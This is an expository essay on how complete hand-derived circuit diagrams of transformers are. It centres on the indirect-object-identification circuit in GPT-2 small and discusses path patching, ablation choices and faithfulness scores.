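# How complete a hand-derived circuit diagram of a language model can be

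## What a circuit diagram of a transformer shows

A circuit diagram of a language model shows the internal parts that produce one of the model's behaviours and the connections between those parts. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained neural networks, make these diagrams by experiment. They pick a behaviour, interfere with one internal part at a time, observe how the output changes, and draw the parts that affect the behaviour as a graph. This graph, called the circuit, is a subgraph of the model's full computational graph. In a hand-derived circuit, people choose each experiment and label each part instead of leaving the search to an algorithm.

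A diagram of this kind deliberately omits most of the model. Researchers have not settled how much of the relevant computation it captures, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists incompleteness as an open problem. Much of the evidence comes from one circuit that Wang, Variengien and colleagues worked out in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). The circuit is in GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019.

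### The parts of the model

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the network design behind most current language models. It reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token at each position. It first turns each token into an embedding, a vector (list) of 768 numbers that encodes the token and its position. Twelve layers follow, each consisting of an attention layer and then an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Each attention layer and MLP computes something from the vector it receives and adds the result to that vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel, since it does no processing itself.

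After the last layer, then, the stream at any position is a plain sum (apart from some constant terms):

final stream = embedding + outputs of 144 attention heads + outputs of 12 MLPs

Circuit work rests on this fact. Every component's contribution is a separate term, which a researcher can measure, remove or swap for another.

Attention heads are the components that move information from one position to another. GPT-2 small has twelve in each layer. A head computes a query, a key and a value vector from the stream at each position. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and converts the results into weights that sum to one. Researchers say the head "attends" to the positions with large weights. The head then averages the values using those weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix and adds the result to the stream at the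 current position. Queries and keys therefore determine where information comes from, and values determine what information moves. An earlier head can influence a later head's queries, keys or values, so a careful diagram specifies which of these each arrow enters.

Textbooks usually describe the outputs of a layer's attention heads as stacked together and multiplied by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that multiplying each head's output by its own block of that matrix and adding the results is exactly equivalent, so a diagram can draw the heads as separate nodes without approximation.

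An MLP processes each position separately. It expands that position's vector into a hidden layer four times as wide, applies a non-linear function to each number, and projects the result back down. MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and their non-linearity prevents the use of the algebra that makes attention heads comparatively easy to analyse. For that reason, Elhage and colleagues mostly studied models without MLPs.

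Layer normalisation subtracts the stream vector's mean and divides by its spread before each attention layer and MLP, and once more at the end. An "unembedding" matrix then turns the final normalised vector into logits, one score for each of roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary, and a further step converts these scores into probabilities. The division in layer normalisation complicates circuit diagrams because the divisor depends on the whole stream, so the effect of one term on the logits depends slightly on all the others.

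### One model, several drawings

The same forward pass (the run from input to output) can take the form of several different graphs. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, use a network with just two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to the stream:

output = x + f₀(x) + f₁(x + f₀(x))

In the coarsest drawing the layers are nodes on a shared stream. Changing the output of f₀ changes everything downstream, both what f₁ receives and what reaches the final sum. A finer drawing has a separate edge for every direct connection, of which there are six: from x to f₀, to f₁ and to the output, from f₀ to f₁ and to the output, and from f₁ to the output. Now a researcher can alter what f₁ receives from f₀ while the final sum still gets the original. The finest drawing gives each occurrence of x its own label:

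output = x₀ + f₀(x₁) + f₁(x₂ + f₀(x₃))

Each of the four copies of x starts exactly one path, which is a chain of connections from input to output. Path patching is based on the idea that changing the input to one copy, such as x₃, while leaving the others unchanged tests only that copy's path, in this case through f₀ and then f₁. The rewriting is exact, but the paths are not independent, because those from x₂ and x₃ both pass through f₁, which is non-linear, so their effects may not simply add.

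Diagrams that show the connections between components can distinguish mechanisms that look identical in a diagram of components alone. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) compares an arrangement where component A affects the output only through component B with one where A affects the output directly, while B receives A's signal and strengthens or cancels it. Intervening on whole components does not distinguish the two, because A and B matter in both, but intervening on the direct connection from A to the output does. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) states its hypotheses about GPT-2 as paths, such as one from attention layer 10 through MLP 10 to the logits and another that also passes through MLP 11.

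A circuit diagram grows quickly as it becomes more detailed. With heads and MLPs as nodes, GPT-2 small has 156 components and 11,611 edges, or 32,491 edges if each head's query, key and value inputs count separately. There are far more paths than edges. In each layer, a path can skip the attention layer or pass through one of its twelve heads, and can then skip the MLP or pass through it. This gives 26 options per layer and 26¹² paths, about 95 quadrillion, without distinguishing token positions. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, left path-level tests out of their experiments because the number of paths grows exponentially with depth.

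Researchers also choose how large a node is, from a whole layer to an attention head, a single neuron or a feature, which is a direction in activation space that represents one property of the input. According to Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, "circuit" originally referred to connected features, and later work extended it to connected components. Wang and colleagues use components as nodes, specifically attention heads at particular token positions. The MLPs and layer normalisation still run but don't appear as nodes.

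### Indirect object identification

Wang and colleagues chose to study a behaviour called indirect object identification, or IOI. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". The token positions are labelled IO for the indirect object, "Mary", and S1 and S2 for the first and second occurrences of the subject, "John". The model makes its prediction at the last token, "to". Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates, in both name orders, with names from a list of 100 English first names. Every name, place and object is a single token, so sentences from the same template line up position by position.

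The main measure is the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Over 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56 and preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The logit difference doesn't measure how probable either name is relative to the rest of the vocabulary, and the right name's mean probability was only 49%. A component that raises both names' logits equally doesn't change the difference, however important it is for getting the model to produce a name.

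The finished diagram contains 26 of the 144 heads. Some heads at S2 attend back to S1, or to the token just after it, and write a signal that the name has occurred before and where. Heads at the last position read that signal from S2 and write it into the queries of the name mover heads, which shifts their attention away from both occurrences of "John". The name mover heads attend to "Mary" instead and copy that name towards the logits. Each arrow in the diagram thus represents the claim that one particular head, at a given position, changes the query of another.

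### Removing a part

Researchers test such a claim by ablating components, which means overwriting their outputs while the model runs. Three common replacements are zeros (zero ablation), the component's average output over a reference set of inputs (mean ablation), and the component's output on one other input (resample ablation).

In an invented example, a head writes two numbers at the last position of our sentence. The first is 4 on every sentence of this type and raises the logits of all names. The second depends on which name is the answer, and here it is 3. The logit of "Mary" is the first number plus the second, the logit of "John" is the first minus the second, and the logit of "the" is always 2. On four reference sentences, the head writes (4, 3), (4, −3), (4, 1) and (4, −1), which average to (4, 0).

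| Ablation | Head's output | "Mary" | "John" | "the" | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 3) | 7 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Zero | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Mean | (4, 0) | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Resample, from the second reference sentence | (4, −3) | 1 | 7 | 2 | −6 |

Zero ablation destroys all the information in the head's output, including the part that made a name likely, so "the" becomes the top prediction. Mean ablation keeps whatever is constant across the reference sentences and destroys whatever varies, so the model still predicts a name, but the two names are equally likely. The logit difference between the names is 0 in both cases, so it doesn't show that zero ablation changed the top prediction from a name to "the". Resample ablation also keeps the constant part but replaces the varying part with another sentence's, and with this particular sentence the model strongly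 favors "John". Averaged over all four reference sentences, resampling would also give a logit difference of 0, but only because the invented head affects the logits linearly. In a real network, mean ablation and averaged resampling can give different results. Mean ablation can also produce a value, such as (4, 0), that the head never writes on any sentence.

Wang and colleagues used mean ablation rather than zero ablation because zero is an arbitrary value, later components may rely on a head's average output as a fixed offset, and zero ablation gave noisy results in practice. They averaged over reference sentences that use the IOI templates with three unrelated names, so that no name repeats. Averaging over the IOI sentences would have preserved the information that one name occurs twice, which is true of all of them and which the task depends on. They also averaged within each template,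 which preserves the grammatical role of every position. These choices can change a circuit's measured quality considerably. They also affect which computation the circuit represents, because the circuit does not have to compute whatever the ablation preserves.

### A circuit for a behaviour, on a set of inputs

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues define a behaviour as input-output pairs on a specific dataset, so the choice of dataset is part of the behaviour. The choice of which inputs to contrast matters just as much, and Heimersheim and Nanda work through several contrasts for IOI. Suppose the original sentence has the names in the order John, Mary, John, and the researcher swaps in activations from a sentence with the order Mary, John, Mary. The right answer changes from Mary to John, but it is still the second name in the sentence. The experiment can therefore find components that carry the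 name but will miss any that carry only its position.

A diagram may not apply outside the chosen inputs. Wang and colleagues added a sentence that repeats the indirect object. For example, they put "Mary had a good day" between the clause where John and Mary go to the store and the one where John gives the milk. On such passages GPT-2 small scored the wrong name higher 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Heads that had attended to S2 now also attended to the second "Mary". This pattern occurs in neither the IOI sentences nor the reference set, and Wang and colleagues say their analysis does not cover it. These errors seem no reason to call the circuit wrong, since nobody had claimed that it covered these sentences.

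### Three senses of "complete"

"Complete" is ambiguous even when the behaviour and the inputs are fixed. It can mean that the circuit reproduces the output, so that the logit difference stays close to the full model's when everything outside the circuit is ablated. Researchers call this faithfulness. A faithful circuit can still omit much of the mechanism. For example, if a model has two separate routes to the same output, and either is enough, a diagram of one can reproduce the output perfectly while leaving out the other.

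A stricter requirement, which Wang and colleagues call completeness, is that the diagram include every part the model uses for the task, including both routes. This is trivial to meet if the diagram can be any size, because a graph of the entire network reproduces the output and leaves nothing out. For this reason, earlier work cited by Miller and colleagues also requires a circuit to be simple.

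Calling a diagram complete may also mean that it explains what every part computes, which a list of parts does not do. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues call the search for the parts that matter localisation, and they explicitly separate it from working out what those parts compute. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they do not understand how some heads in their own diagram come to attend where they do.

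It is unclear how much explanation is enough. Elhage and colleagues took a model with a single attention layer and no MLPs, and rewrote its parameters as tables that relate tokens directly to other tokens, which left no algorithmic mystery. But one of these tables for a single head has about 2.5 billion entries. They compare understanding the model to understanding a large database, where the meaning of a query is clear but there is far too much data for anyone to hold in their head.

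## Path patching and the argument that it nearly completes the diagram

Ablating an attention head changes everything downstream of it, so the result does not show which later components depend on the head. To justify an arrow between two heads, a researcher has to measure how one affects the other while holding the rest of the model fixed.

Wang and colleagues designed path patching to make that measurement, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues later generalised it to arbitrary sets of paths. *The Same But Different* (2024), which compares models trained in different languages, describes path patching as the most standard technique in mechanistic interpretability. *APP* (2025), which proposes a faster version, lists the original among the most widely used ways to find circuits.

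### The four passes

Path patching needs an original input and an altered one. For IOI, the original is a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The altered input is the matching sentence from the three-name reference set, such as "When Anna and Paul went to the store, Mark gave a drink to", which has no single right answer. The researcher also picks one attention head as the sender and one or more receivers. A receiver is either the query, key or value input of a later head or the final residual stream, from which the model computes the logits.

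A direct path from sender to receiver may pass through MLPs but not through any other attention head. Wang and colleagues isolate the direct paths by running the model four times:

1. Run the model on the altered sentence and store every head's output.
2. Run it on the original sentence and store every head's output.
3. Run it on the original sentence again, but give the sender its stored output from the altered sentence and freeze every other head at its stored output from the original. Let the MLPs and layer norms recompute. Save the queries, keys, values or final stream that would result at the receivers.
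4. Run it on the original sentence once more with nothing frozen, insert the saved values at the receivers, and let everything after them recompute.

The result is the change in logit difference from an ordinary run to the fourth pass, averaged over more than 200 pairs of sentences. A large drop means that the direct paths from sender to receiver carried information the model needed for the task.

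Freezing heads in the third pass stops the sender's change from reaching the receivers through other heads. If the sender is in layer 5 and the receiver in layer 9, a head in layer 7 would normally respond to the sender's altered output and pass the change on. Freezing that head keeps its output fixed. In the fourth pass, the sender has its original output back, so only the receivers are changed directly.

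In an invented example, a model has three heads, A, B and C, in successive layers, and each writes one number to the stream. A writes 2 on the original input and 0 on the altered one. B copies A's number, C writes the sum of A's and B's numbers, and the output is the sum of all three.

| What the researcher alters | B writes | C writes | Output | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
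| A's whole output | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Path from A to B | 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Path from A to C | 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Path from A to the output | 2 | 4 | 6 | 2 |

For the path from A to C, the third pass freezes B at 2, so C receives 0 from A and 2 from B and would write 2. The fourth pass replaces C's usual 4 with that 2. The path from A to B has the largest effect because B's change reaches both C and the output. The effect measured for an arrow therefore includes everything that happens after the receiver. The three separate drops add up to the total of 8 only because every step in this model is linear; in GPT-2 small, some steps are not.

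The MLPs recompute in the third pass, so the measurement doesn't separate the direct connection between two heads through the residual stream from the routes through the MLPs in between. An arrow in the finished diagram from a head in layer 3 to a head in layer 8 stands for all of these routes together.

### Working back from the logits

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. At each step they took the heads they had already found as receivers, tried every earlier head as a sender, and kept those with a large effect. As *The Same But Different* points out, path patching only identifies important heads, so each step needed separate experiments to work out what the new heads do.

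The first sweep used the final residual stream at the last token as its receiver. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large direct effect on the logits. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer number first, both numbers counted from zero) sharply lowered the logit difference. Patching 10.7 and 11.10 raised it, so those two heads normally reduce the model's preference for the right answer.

The first three are the name movers. On average they put 0.59 of their attention on the indirect object, "Mary" in our example. The more a name mover attended to a name, the more its output pointed towards that name's logit, with a correlation above 0.81. To check whether this was peculiar to IOI sentences, Wang and colleagues also tested whether the heads copy names in general. They took the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP, multiplied it by the head's value and output matrices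 as if the head attended only to that position, and converted the result to logits. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time for all three heads, and less than 20% of the time for an average head. I see no obvious reading of these results other than that the heads copy the names they attend to.

The negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10, also attend to names but write in the opposite direction, which lowers the logit of whatever name they attend to. With the sign of their matrices flipped, they pass the same copying test 98% of the time, compared with 12% for an average head. Wang and colleagues speculate that such heads hedge the model's predictions, which limits the training loss when the model is wrong. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), which uses the published IOI circuit as a test case, credits McDougall and colleagues with later describing 10.7 more generally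 as a copy-suppression head, which lowers the score of a token the model would otherwise copy from earlier in the text.

In the next sweep, Wang and colleagues looked for what makes the name movers attend to "Mary" and not to "John". The receivers were the name movers' queries at the last token, and four heads stood out: 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. On average, these heads put 0.51 of their attention on S2, the second "John". When Wang and colleagues patched all four paths at once, the name movers attended more to S1, the first "John", and less to "Mary". They named the four S-inhibition heads because they normally reduce attention to the subject.

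The output of the S-inhibition heads carries two signals, one identifying the repeated name and the other the position of its first occurrence. To separate them, Wang and colleagues replaced this output with output from specially constructed sentences. For instance, swapping the first two names gives "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The repeated name is still "John", but its first occurrence has moved, so the swap inverts only the position signal.

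With both signals intact, the logit difference was 3.55. It fell to 1.77 with only the name signal inverted, to −0.99 with only the position signal inverted, and to −3.16 with both inverted. A simple sum fits these results and those for random names with a mean error of 7% of the baseline:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position signal + 0.99 × name signal

Each signal counts as 1 when intact and −1 when inverted, and a random name counts as 0. Position matters more than the name. The position seems to be relative, because the logit difference stayed almost unchanged when the outputs came from sentences with a longer opening but the same distance between S1 and S2.

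The S-inhibition heads attend to S2, but their output depends on the location of S1, so some earlier head must have written that location into the stream at S2. A sweep with the S-inhibition heads' values as receivers found four such heads. Two of them, 0.1 and 3.0, attend from S2 back to S1, and Wang and colleagues named them duplicate-token heads. The other two, 5.5 and 6.9, attend from S2 to the token just after S1, as induction heads usually do. When a token repeats, an induction head, which Elhage and colleagues had described in small models, attends to whatever followed that token the first time.

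An induction head can do this only if an earlier head has already marked each position with the token before it. Wang and colleagues therefore ran another sweep, using the induction heads' keys at the token after S1 as receivers, and found heads 2.2 and 4.11. Both attend mainly to the previous token, so they are the previous-token heads.

Two kinds of evidence support these roles. The first comes from text unrelated to IOI, sequences of 100 random tokens, each repeated once. On these, heads 2.2 and 4.11 attended to the previous token more than any other heads in the model. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the top five for induction, and 0.1 and 3.0 were among the top three for attending to an earlier copy of the same token. The second comes from replacing the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads with outputs from sentences where the position signal differed. This lowered the logit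 difference by at least 88% as much as the same replacement in the S-inhibition heads. Changing the names but not their positions had less than 8% of that effect. So these early heads supply the position signal, but apparently not the name signal.

The evidence is weaker for three more heads, found in a sweep on the S-inhibition heads' keys. Head 0.10 attends to S1 but also to the tokens in between. It did not stand out in the random-token test, though in ordinary web text it does attend to earlier copies of a repeated name. Heads 5.8 and 5.9 attend only loosely to the token after S1. Wang and colleagues called all three "fuzzy" versions of the duplicate-token and induction heads. They also list checks they skipped for lack of time, such as whether the duplicate-token heads' weights really compare tokens for equality and copy positions.

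The finished circuit has 26 heads in seven classes.

| Class | Heads | Active at | Receivers in the sweep that found them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Last token | Final stream |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Last token | Final stream |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Last token | Final stream, with the name movers ablated |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Last token | Name movers' queries |
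| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 3.0, 0.10 | S2 | S-inhibition heads' values (keys for 0.10) |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 6.9, 5.8, 5.9 | S2 | S-inhibition heads' values (keys for 5.8 and 5.9) |
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Token after S1 | Induction heads' keys |

Wang and colleagues report that the circuit contains 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a token position. The figure is small partly because they count each head at only one position in the sentence. The circuit includes 18% of the model's heads. Choosing which heads to include also took some judgement. The abstract of the conference version counts 28 heads, still in seven classes.

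### What the search left out

Wang and colleagues studied only attention heads because the task depends on moving information between positions. The MLPs, layer norms and embeddings keep running in every experiment, so the circuit's performance depends on computation that the diagram doesn't explain.

The 26 heads can't perform the task without MLPs that the diagram does not show. Ablating the first MLP alone reverses the sign of the logit difference. Ablating any other MLP alone does little, but ablating all the MLPs after the first together lowers the logit difference from about 3.6 to −1.1, so on average the model gives the wrong name a higher logit than the right one. This doesn't show that the later MLPs do anything specific to IOI, because they may do general processing that every head relies on, and replacing eleven MLP layers with averages may put the residual stream in a state the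 model never normally reaches.

Path patching can include MLPs, so leaving them out was a choice. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* worked backward in the same way on a task where GPT-2 completes a span of years with a later year, and it treated both MLPs and attention heads as possible senders and receivers. Its altered inputs had a starting year ending in 01. With these inputs, a component that normally favours years after the real starting year favours any year after 01, and the model makes larger errors.

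Wang and colleagues also left some routes between heads unexamined. They did not trace the name movers' values, because those heads already appeared to copy whatever they attended to. They did not trace the name movers' keys either, reasoning that "Mary" comes early in the sentence, so its key probably contains little task-specific information. Both reasons are plausible, but they did not measure the effect of either route. For the S-inhibition heads, they tested the queries, keys and values, and found no significant effect through the queries.

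Working backwards can also miss heads, because once a sweep has discarded a head, nobody looks for the heads that feed it. If twenty heads each had an effect slightly too small to notice, the search would miss all twenty and everything upstream of them.

A more exhaustive search would take a lot of computation. Barez and colleagues list the large number of candidate paths as path patching's main limitation. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) automated one step of the work, the search for the connections that matter. They describe the early hand-derived circuits as the product of "considerable effort and intuition". Automation has not entirely replaced the manual approach. *APP* warns that automatically found circuits can be noisy and can omit components that push against the right answer, which is what the negative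 name movers do.

### An optimistic reading in six premises

Some descriptions of this work make the result sound nearly complete. *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, on the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda's website, calls the IOI circuit perhaps the third example of a well-understood circuit in a real model. *The Same But Different* says that researchers have used path patching to identify "full circuits". *Circuit Discovery*, a teaching page by Yao and Prakash (2024), contrasts earlier studies of single features or neurons with work on the "entire end-to-end circuit" for a task.

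None of these amounts to a claim that path patching captures nearly all of the relevant computation. Yao and Prakash go on to ask how anyone knows that the circuit is the correct one. Wang and colleagues say only that their circuit completes the bulk of the task, and they report that it fails their most demanding tests. But an optimistic reader could build a stronger argument from the same material:

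1. All influence of the input on the output runs along paths through the model.
2. Ablation tests measure what the circuit does.
3. Testing one part at a time finds everything the model uses.
4. A few paths carry nearly all of the effect.
5. Attention heads and layers are the right units for the diagram.
6. One diagram fits all prompts of the task.

If all six were true, a patient researcher who patched backwards from the logits would get a short list of paths that accounted for almost everything. The argument depends on all six. If many small paths mattered together, for example, the list would leave out much of the effect even if every measurement were accurate.

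### Why all influence runs along paths

The architecture implies that all influence runs along paths. Each head or MLP takes input only from the residual stream, which contains only the embedding and the outputs of earlier components. A change in the input tokens can therefore reach the logits only through a chain of these connections.

In the simplest transformers, the paths appear as separate terms in an equation. Elhage and colleagues write a model with one attention layer and no MLPs as a product of three factors (embedding, attention layer and unembedding) and multiply it out. Leaving aside layer norms, this gives:

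logits = W_U W_E t + Σ_h W_U W_OV^h W_E (A^h t)

Here t stands for the tokens, W_E for the embedding matrix and W_U for the unembedding matrix. For each head h, A^h contains the attention weights and W_OV^h combines the value and output matrices. The first term is the path that skips every head, and each term in the sum is a path through one head. A second attention layer adds terms for paths through two heads. The attention weights depend on the tokens, so a full account also has to include the paths into each head's queries and keys.

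A model with MLPs can't be written as such a simple sum, but it still has paths, as in the two-layer example earlier. On the scale that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use, the hypothesis that all paths are important explains 100% of the effect by definition.

This makes the premise secure but weak, since it would be equally true of a network with random weights. It guarantees that a complete list of paths exists, but not that the list is short or that anyone could understand it. It also applies only to the full graph. To include all the influence, a diagram with only heads as nodes must let its arrows contain unexplained MLPs.

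### What the other five premises rest on

The remaining premises are claims about what trained models are like, or about what experiments on them show, and they could turn out false.

The best support for trusting ablation results is that the IOI circuit keeps 87% of the model's logit difference when everything outside it is mean-ablated. But the direction of an intervention determines what it tests. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, putting altered activations into a normal run tests whether a part is necessary to maintain the behaviour, while putting normal activations into an altered run tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. In their invented example, a circuit completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", and one of its neurons needs both the output of an attention head and the embedding of "Peace". Restoring the neuron's output brings the behaviour back, but restoring either input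 alone does not, so a researcher who ran only restoration tests would miss both inputs. Wang and colleagues' path patching puts altered activations into a normal run, so it would catch both.

That direction has the opposite weakness. If either of two parts is enough on its own, removing one changes nothing, so a researcher who tests them one at a time will conclude that neither matters. The same thing happened at a larger scale with the later MLPs, which seemed dispensable when tested individually but were needed as a group. The backup name movers take over when the name movers are removed, and Wang and colleagues found them only because they ablated several heads at once.

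Earlier work gives some independent reason to expect a few paths to dominate. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues cite studies of residual networks, the broader family that includes transformers, in which a small set of fairly short paths often contributed most of the effect. The first IOI sweep fits this, since only a handful of heads had a large direct effect on the logits. But most of the effect is still well short of nearly all of it. Barez and colleagues write that a circuit is rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically explains 60–80% of the variance in behaviour.

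Heads are a natural choice of unit because each adds its own term to the stream, but the S-inhibition heads output both a name signal and a position signal, and an arrow between heads doesn't distinguish the two. Heads can also contribute to more than one behaviour. Most of the name movers, including the negative and backup ones, also affected next-token predictions on the repeated random tokens, which contained no names.

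The IOI experiments mostly report averages over many sentences, so the resulting diagram may not fit every prompt. Barez and colleagues explain that averaging reduces noise from individual examples, but it can also hide real differences between them. A head that raised the logit difference by 1 in half of the sentences and lowered it by 1 in the other half would have an average effect of zero, so a search based on averages would leave it out. Barez and colleagues describe newer methods that find a separate circuit for each prompt, partly because the relevant computation can vary substantially between natural-language inputs.

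## Faithfulness, or how much of the behaviour the circuit reproduces

The second premise of the optimistic argument is that ablation tests measure what a circuit does, and the IOI circuit's 87% is its main support. Wang and colleagues measure faithfulness by the gap between F(M), the intact model's average logit difference, and F(C), the circuit's average with every other head mean-ablated:

|F(M) − F(C)|

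A smaller gap means a more faithful circuit. F(M) is 3.56 and the gap is 0.46, or 13% of F(M), so the circuit reproduces the other 87%.

Leaving heads out of a circuit can make its gap smaller. Wang and colleagues scored a "naive" circuit with 13 of the 26 heads, and its gap was only 0.1. It lacks the negative name movers, which lower the logit difference, and the backup name movers, which can raise it, so the effects of the two omissions may partly cancel. Despite the smaller gap, Wang and colleagues found it easier to show that the naive circuit was incomplete than to show this for the full circuit.

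### Six choices behind the score

Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two had used the same ablation method. They list six choices:

- how large a node is
- whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths
- what to put in place of the original activation
- whether to ablate at every token position or only where the diagram requires it
- whether to destroy the signal in a normal run or restore it in an altered one
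- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else

They then retested the IOI circuit, varying some of these choices along with the prompts and the way of averaging.

| Change to the test | Effect on the IOI circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Rises, to roughly 150% on average |
| Resample ablation instead of mean ablation | Falls |
| Ablate at all token positions, ignoring those in the diagram | Falls |
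| Use more reference sentences for the mean | Rises |
| Test only sentences that name the subject first | Higher than for sentences that name the indirect object first |
| Average each sentence's percentage | Higher than dividing one average by the other |

The change from nodes to edges matters most for the diagram, because Wang and colleagues drew edges but tested nodes. They ablated the heads outside the circuit, which left every connection among the heads inside it, including those the diagram omits. For example, the previous-token heads could still write directly to the name movers, although the diagram has no arrow between them. The 87% therefore applies to a larger graph than the one they drew. When Miller and colleagues also ablated the edges missing from the diagram, the circuit's preference for the right name became about 1.5 times as strong as the full model's.

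The faithfulness score rose steadily as the reference set grew. Wang and colleagues had used around seven sentences per template. A mean over so few sentences probably still reflects the particular names in them, which could lead the model to a wrong answer. A mean over many sentences comes closer to only removing information.

### Averages and single sentences

The 87% is one average divided by another. Miller and colleagues also computed a percentage for each sentence and averaged those, which gave substantially higher scores. The following invented example shows how the two methods can give different results on the same data.

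| | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model's logit difference | 4 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Circuit's logit difference | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Circuit as a percentage of full model | 50% | 100% | 300% | 150% |

The ratio of the means is 3 divided by 3, or 100%, and the mean of the ratios is 150%. Wang and colleagues' formula gives a gap of zero, a perfect score, even though the circuit matches the model on only one sentence out of three. This happens because the circuit's errors on sentences 1 and 3 cancel. Averaging the absolute values of the errors would give a gap of about 1.3.

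If the percentages are averaged, a single sentence on which the full model barely prefers either name can dominate the result. If the full model's logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, the circuit scores 20,000% on that sentence. Miller and colleagues found outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. Neither average is a good summary on its own, so a researcher who wants to know whether the circuit works has to look at how the scores vary across sentences.

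Faithfulness scores for individual IOI sentences vary widely, and few are near 100%. The middle half of the scores alone spans up to 50 percentage points. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit is faithful on average but not for many individual sentences, and they recommend reporting the worst case along with the average. A wide spread could mean that the diagram is missing something or that the model uses different circuits for different sentences, and the score can't be used to tell which.

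### Scores above 100%

A circuit that scores 150% has a much stronger preference for the right name than the whole model does. It performs the task better, but the diagram is meant to explain the model, so the excess is an error. By Wang and colleagues' formula, a circuit scoring 150% of the model's 3.56 has a gap of 1.78, almost four times the gap they reported.

A circuit that scores above 100% usually lacks something that works against the right answer, as the negative name movers do. The 26-head circuit already includes both negative name movers, so its 150% must come from some other missing connection or from the ablation itself. Anyone who treats a higher score as better will tend to leave parts that work against the right answer out of the diagram, although the model uses them on every sentence.

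### Two other hand-derived circuits

Miller and colleagues also retested two other circuits, in case the IOI circuit was atypical. Heimersheim and Janiak had found one of them in a four-layer model with no MLPs. This circuit predicts the name of the next argument in a docstring, the comment that documents a Python function. In the original test, it gave the right name for 58% of prompts, compared with 56% for the full model.

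Heimersheim and Janiak specified edges and token positions in their diagram but tested it by resampling nodes at all positions. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, the circuit scored much higher with mean ablation than with resample ablation. Restricting the circuit to the diagram's token positions lowered the score considerably for both nodes and edges, which suggests that the model does much of the computation at positions the diagram leaves out.

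The other circuit, which Nanda and colleagues found in a larger model called Pythia 2.8B, recalls whether a named athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. It did far better with mean ablation than with resample ablation, which reduced its accuracy to zero, compared with 33% for random guessing. The replacement activations in resample ablation always came from an athlete in a different sport, so they pushed the model towards that sport.

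This result is weaker evidence about the diagram than the others are. Nanda and colleagues were looking for where the model recalls the fact and had not claimed to find the whole circuit. Miller and colleagues agree that the low score doesn't contradict them, though a reader who saw only the accuracy of zero could easily think it did.

### Whether the ablation defines the task

Miller and colleagues argue that a set of prompts has no single best circuit until someone also chooses an ablation, because the ablation partly determines what the circuit has to do. Under zero ablation, an IOI circuit has to include whatever makes the model produce a name at all, but this isn't necessary under mean ablation over sentences from the same templates. The same holds in a tiny model compiled from a known program, where one connection belongs to the circuit under zero ablation but not under resample ablation.

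One reply is that a clearly stated question determines which ablation to use. A researcher who asks which parts could reproduce the behaviour from scratch should use zero ablation. If the question is which parts distinguish "Mary" from "John" in a sentence of this kind, the replacements should come from otherwise similar sentences. Even the term "mean ablation" is vague unless the reference set is specified. A mean over ordinary web text would remove the signal that a name should come next, much as zero ablation does.

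On this view, mean and resample ablation both estimate the same quantity, the circuit's expected output when the rest of the model carries no relevant information. Resampling from a single sentence adds that sentence's bias, but averaging the outputs of many resampled runs would remove it. Mean ablation instead averages the activations before the later layers process them, which can give a different result from averaging the outputs. Suppose a later step outputs its input if it is positive and 0 otherwise, and the ablated component writes 2 or −2 equally often. Mean ablation gives this step an input of 0, so it outputs 0, whereas separate runs output 2 or 0 equally often, for an average of 1.

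The reply seems right to me about the choice of replacement, and it explains much of why the scores disagree. But it makes the IOI result look worse. A test of whether this diagram, with these edges at these positions, explains the choice between the names should ablate edges at specific positions. Miller and colleagues agree that this test best represents Wang and colleagues' hypothesis, and the median score under it is well over 100%.

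Optimal ablation, which Li and Janson proposed in 2024, tries to avoid an arbitrary replacement by learning one. It replaces an ablated activation with a constant vector chosen to make the model's average loss on the task as small as possible:

a* = the constant a that minimises the average loss over x of M(x), with the activation set to a

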